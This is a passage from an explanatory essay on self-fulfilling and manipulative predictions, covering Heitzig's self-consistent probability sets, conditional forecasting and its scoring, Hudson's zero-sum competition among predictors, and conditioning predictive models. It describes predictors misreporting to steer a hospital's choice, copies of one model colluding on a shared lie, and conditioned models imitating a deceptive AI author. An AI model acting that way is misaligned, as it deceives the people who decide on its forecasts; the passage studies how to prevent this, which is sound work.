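Heitzig wants to replace the Scaffold's choice with a rule that fixes the answer. The startup founder's question doesn't settle whether her oracle should announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the answer that commits to the least about the future. If that means the answer closest to 0.5, the oracle would announce 0.8, the unstable one. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead.

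Let *f*(*C*) be the event's chance after the oracle announces the set *C*, and let *f*(∅) be its chance if the oracle gives no answer. It might seem enough to require that *f*(*C*) belong to *C*. But "anything from 0 to 1" always passes this test, and the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass it too, so the oracle would still have to choose. Heitzig therefore calls a set strongly self-consistent if

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

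Here *C*′ is any part of the set that readers might act on, including no part. The set contains exactly the chances that could result from their choice, and the oracle reports the smallest such set.

To see why there is a smallest one, let *F*(*C*) be the set of all reactions to parts of *C*. Enlarging *C* never removes anything from *F*(*C*). *F*(*C*) lies inside *C* for at least one set *C*, the whole range from 0 to 1. Let *M* be the overlap of all sets with this property.

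Every subset of *M* is also a subset of each of the sets we started with, so *F*(*M*) lies inside each of them and therefore inside *M*. Applying *F* again shows that *F*(*F*(*M*)) lies inside *F*(*M*). *F*(*M*) is therefore one of the sets we started with, so *M* lies inside *F*(*M*) and the two are equal. *M* is the smallest strongly self-consistent set because all the others were among the sets we intersected. It contains *f*(∅), so it isn't empty.

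This argument is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem and works even if the reaction isn't continuous. For example, no single number is correct for the traffic app, because the chance of a jam is 10% when the app predicts more than 50% and 90% otherwise. If drivers respond to the highest number in the set, and the chance of a jam is 90% without a forecast, the smallest set is {10%, 90%}.

Sets of scattered numbers are awkward to use, so Heitzig also describes a version that reports an interval. For the bank, suppose that the chance of failure is 0.4 if the agency says nothing, and that depositors respond to the top of any interval it announces. The reaction is then 0.3 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the top. The calculation starts from the no-answer chance and widens the interval to include each new reaction:

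| Interval so far | Chance of failure if depositors respond to its top |
|---|---|
| 0.4 only | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 (the limit) | 0.6 |

The agency announces "40% to 60%", and the bank then has a 60% chance of failing. If depositors responded to the middle of the interval instead, the chance would be 55%, which is also inside it. Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the chance of failure when the agency gives no answer to the self-consistent prediction reached by repeated correction from that starting point. The proof assumes that the reaction to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the number rises. It also assumes that the reaction to a range is no weaker than the weakest reaction to a single number in it, and no stronger than the strongest.

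The interval is a weaker guarantee than it seems. Depositors who respond to a number from 0.4 to 0.6 cannot bring the chance below 0.5, so the lower half contains only the chance there would have been without an answer and values included to fill the gap.

### Using a wide range

Whether an interval of 40% to 60% is useful depends on the decision. A regulator who would step in at any risk above 30% can act on it, but an investor who should sell only if the risk exceeds 50% cannot tell whether to sell. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the upper end of the range to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it, or refer the case to someone else. With a 5% limit on the risk of harm, for instance, it might release an answer rated 1% to 3%, withhold one rated 8% to 20%, and refer one rated 2% to 20% to a person. If most answers to important questions had wide ranges, people would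 have to make most of the important decisions.

The founder's case is harder. Heitzig calculates the smallest set by assuming that the founder and her investors find ambiguity unsettling. The set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out the optimistic answers because the chance of success with no answer, 0.4, is below the unstable value of 0.8. A variant that must include every self-consistent number gives 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing that range leads to a success rate of about 41%, nearly the same as giving no answer.

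Once the designers adopt either rule, the oracle has no choice about what to answer. But the founder would hear a gloomy forecast under one rule and an almost uninformative one under the other, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. The method stops the oracle from choosing an outcome it favours, but the rule's effect on the founder still isn't neutral.

It also requires a good estimate of how people would react to sets that the oracle never announces. Heitzig would train a network to predict those reactions and let a separate program search for the smallest set, so that the network's score wouldn't depend on which set the program selected. But real outcomes show only how people react to the announced set, which Heitzig lists as an unsolved problem.

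### Asking what would happen under each action

A decision-maker can often avoid self-fulfilling predictions by asking what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever a forecast gives a Covid outbreak a chance above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and nothing else does, every forecast is wrong. But the forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements are true whatever the government decides.

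Conditional forecasting works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action in the question. A regulator might ask how likely a bank is to fail with and without a government guarantee. If depositors also read the answer, it can start a run whether or not the government guarantees the bank. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome in other ways, a correct conditional forecast is not guaranteed to exist without further assumptions about how people react.

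Scoring such forecasts creates another problem, because the decision-maker takes only one action and never sees what the others would have done. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an example from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* by Othman and Sandholm (2010). Put in medical terms, treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. A hospital asks a predictor about both, uses whichever sounds better, and gives the predictor a logarithmic score based on the result:

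| Reported cure rate for A | Reported cure rate for B | Treatment used | Predictor's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.56 |

The predictor scores better by lying about treatment A so that the hospital chooses treatment B, whose results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient gets treatment A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if the hospital always picks the treatment with the best predicted results and the rule doesn't favour some outcomes over others.

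Hudson discusses two earlier ways around this result. The hospital could sometimes choose at random, giving every treatment some chance, but it would then occasionally have to use even terrible treatments. It could instead reward the predictor according to how well patients do, but that gives the predictor a stake in the outcome and requires a complete statement of what the hospital values, which is difficult to write.

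Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so that making outcomes easier to predict earns nothing. If two similar banks hear the same forecast *q* and fail independently, the scorer can use

(*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂),

where each *y* is 1 if that bank fails and 0 if it survives. On average, this equals the squared gap between *q* and the true chance. A forecast of 60% then scores 0 and one of 100% scores 0.04, so the correct forecast wins. But the method needs repeated events, and all three of the founder's self-consistent answers would score 0, so the predictor would still have a choice.

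### Making predictors compete

Hudson's own solution uses two or more predictors and scores each one relative to the others:

score of predictor *i* = *s*(*pᵢ*, *y*) − the average of *s*(*pⱼ*, *y*) over the other predictors.

Here *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule, *pᵢ* is predictor *i*'s forecast for the action taken, and *y* is the outcome. The predictors' final scores always add up to zero. If the hospital uses the more predictable treatment, every honest predictor's ordinary score improves by the same amount, so nobody's final score rises.

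Suppose one predictor falsely reports 20% for treatment A and another truthfully reports 50%. The hospital believes the more hopeful report on each treatment, so it uses A. The liar's average score is then −0.22 and the honest predictor's is +0.22. If both lie, the hospital uses B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth.

Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the hospital picks the best treatment and every report about that treatment is true. Only zero-sum scoring can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes. Predictors have less incentive to be accurate about treatments the hospital doesn't use, but the hospital can strengthen that incentive by choosing at random among treatments it finds acceptable.

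The list of actions must also be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A predictor could forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal, so the professor orders something cheap and has a disappointing lunch. Listing every meal at every restaurant would prevent this, and Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list keeps the search short. Finding the best of 1,000 options this way takes about ten comparisons.

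To test the scheme, Hudson trained small models in an invented environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately gave each model credit for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Without competition, the models became very accurate at predicting the effects of the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions kept rising and the decision-maker did better.

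In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The models could only output probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether the scheme would restrain a system that can write persuasive explanations.

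The proofs also assume all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can gain by steering the hospital towards the treatment its rival understands least. Suppose the better-informed predictor knows both cure rates, its rival thinks both are 50%, and the hospital averages their reports (another rule Hudson considers). If both report what they believe, the hospital uses A and they tie. If the better-informed predictor instead claims that A cures only 10%, the averages are 30% for A and 37.5% for B, so the hospital uses B and the liar gains 0.13.

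Competition also can't remove a motive that comes from outside the score. Predictors that tell the same lie average a score of zero, just as honest ones do, so two systems with the goal of getting the hospital to use B could tell the same lie without lowering their average scores. This matters especially when the competitors are copies of one model, as in Hudson's experiments, because they may share any hidden goal. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for human experts who care which decision their client makes.

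### Choosing the situation a language model predicts

A user can give a language model text from an imagined situation and ask it to continue, instead of asking about an action. For example, a user who wants help with AI safety might supply the title page of an excellent research paper from 2040 and let the model predict the rest. Rubi and Johannes suggest this approach as a way to get predictions about worlds in which the model's answer has no influence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, including Hudson, examined it in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

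Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the title page is also evidence about who wrote the paper. If AI systems will probably write most of the best research by 2040, an accurate model will predict what such a system would write, and that system might be trying to deceive its readers. The better the work a user asks for, the more likely the imagined author is an AI. The user can add details that make a human author more likely, but this limits how advanced the work can be.

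Describing a world without AI would avoid that problem, but Rubi and Johannes think that researchers in such a world would be poor guides to delaying the development of dangerous AI, though they might still produce useful safety research. Rubi and Johannes also warn that, because nobody can observe the imagined world to check the prediction, training may favour worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.
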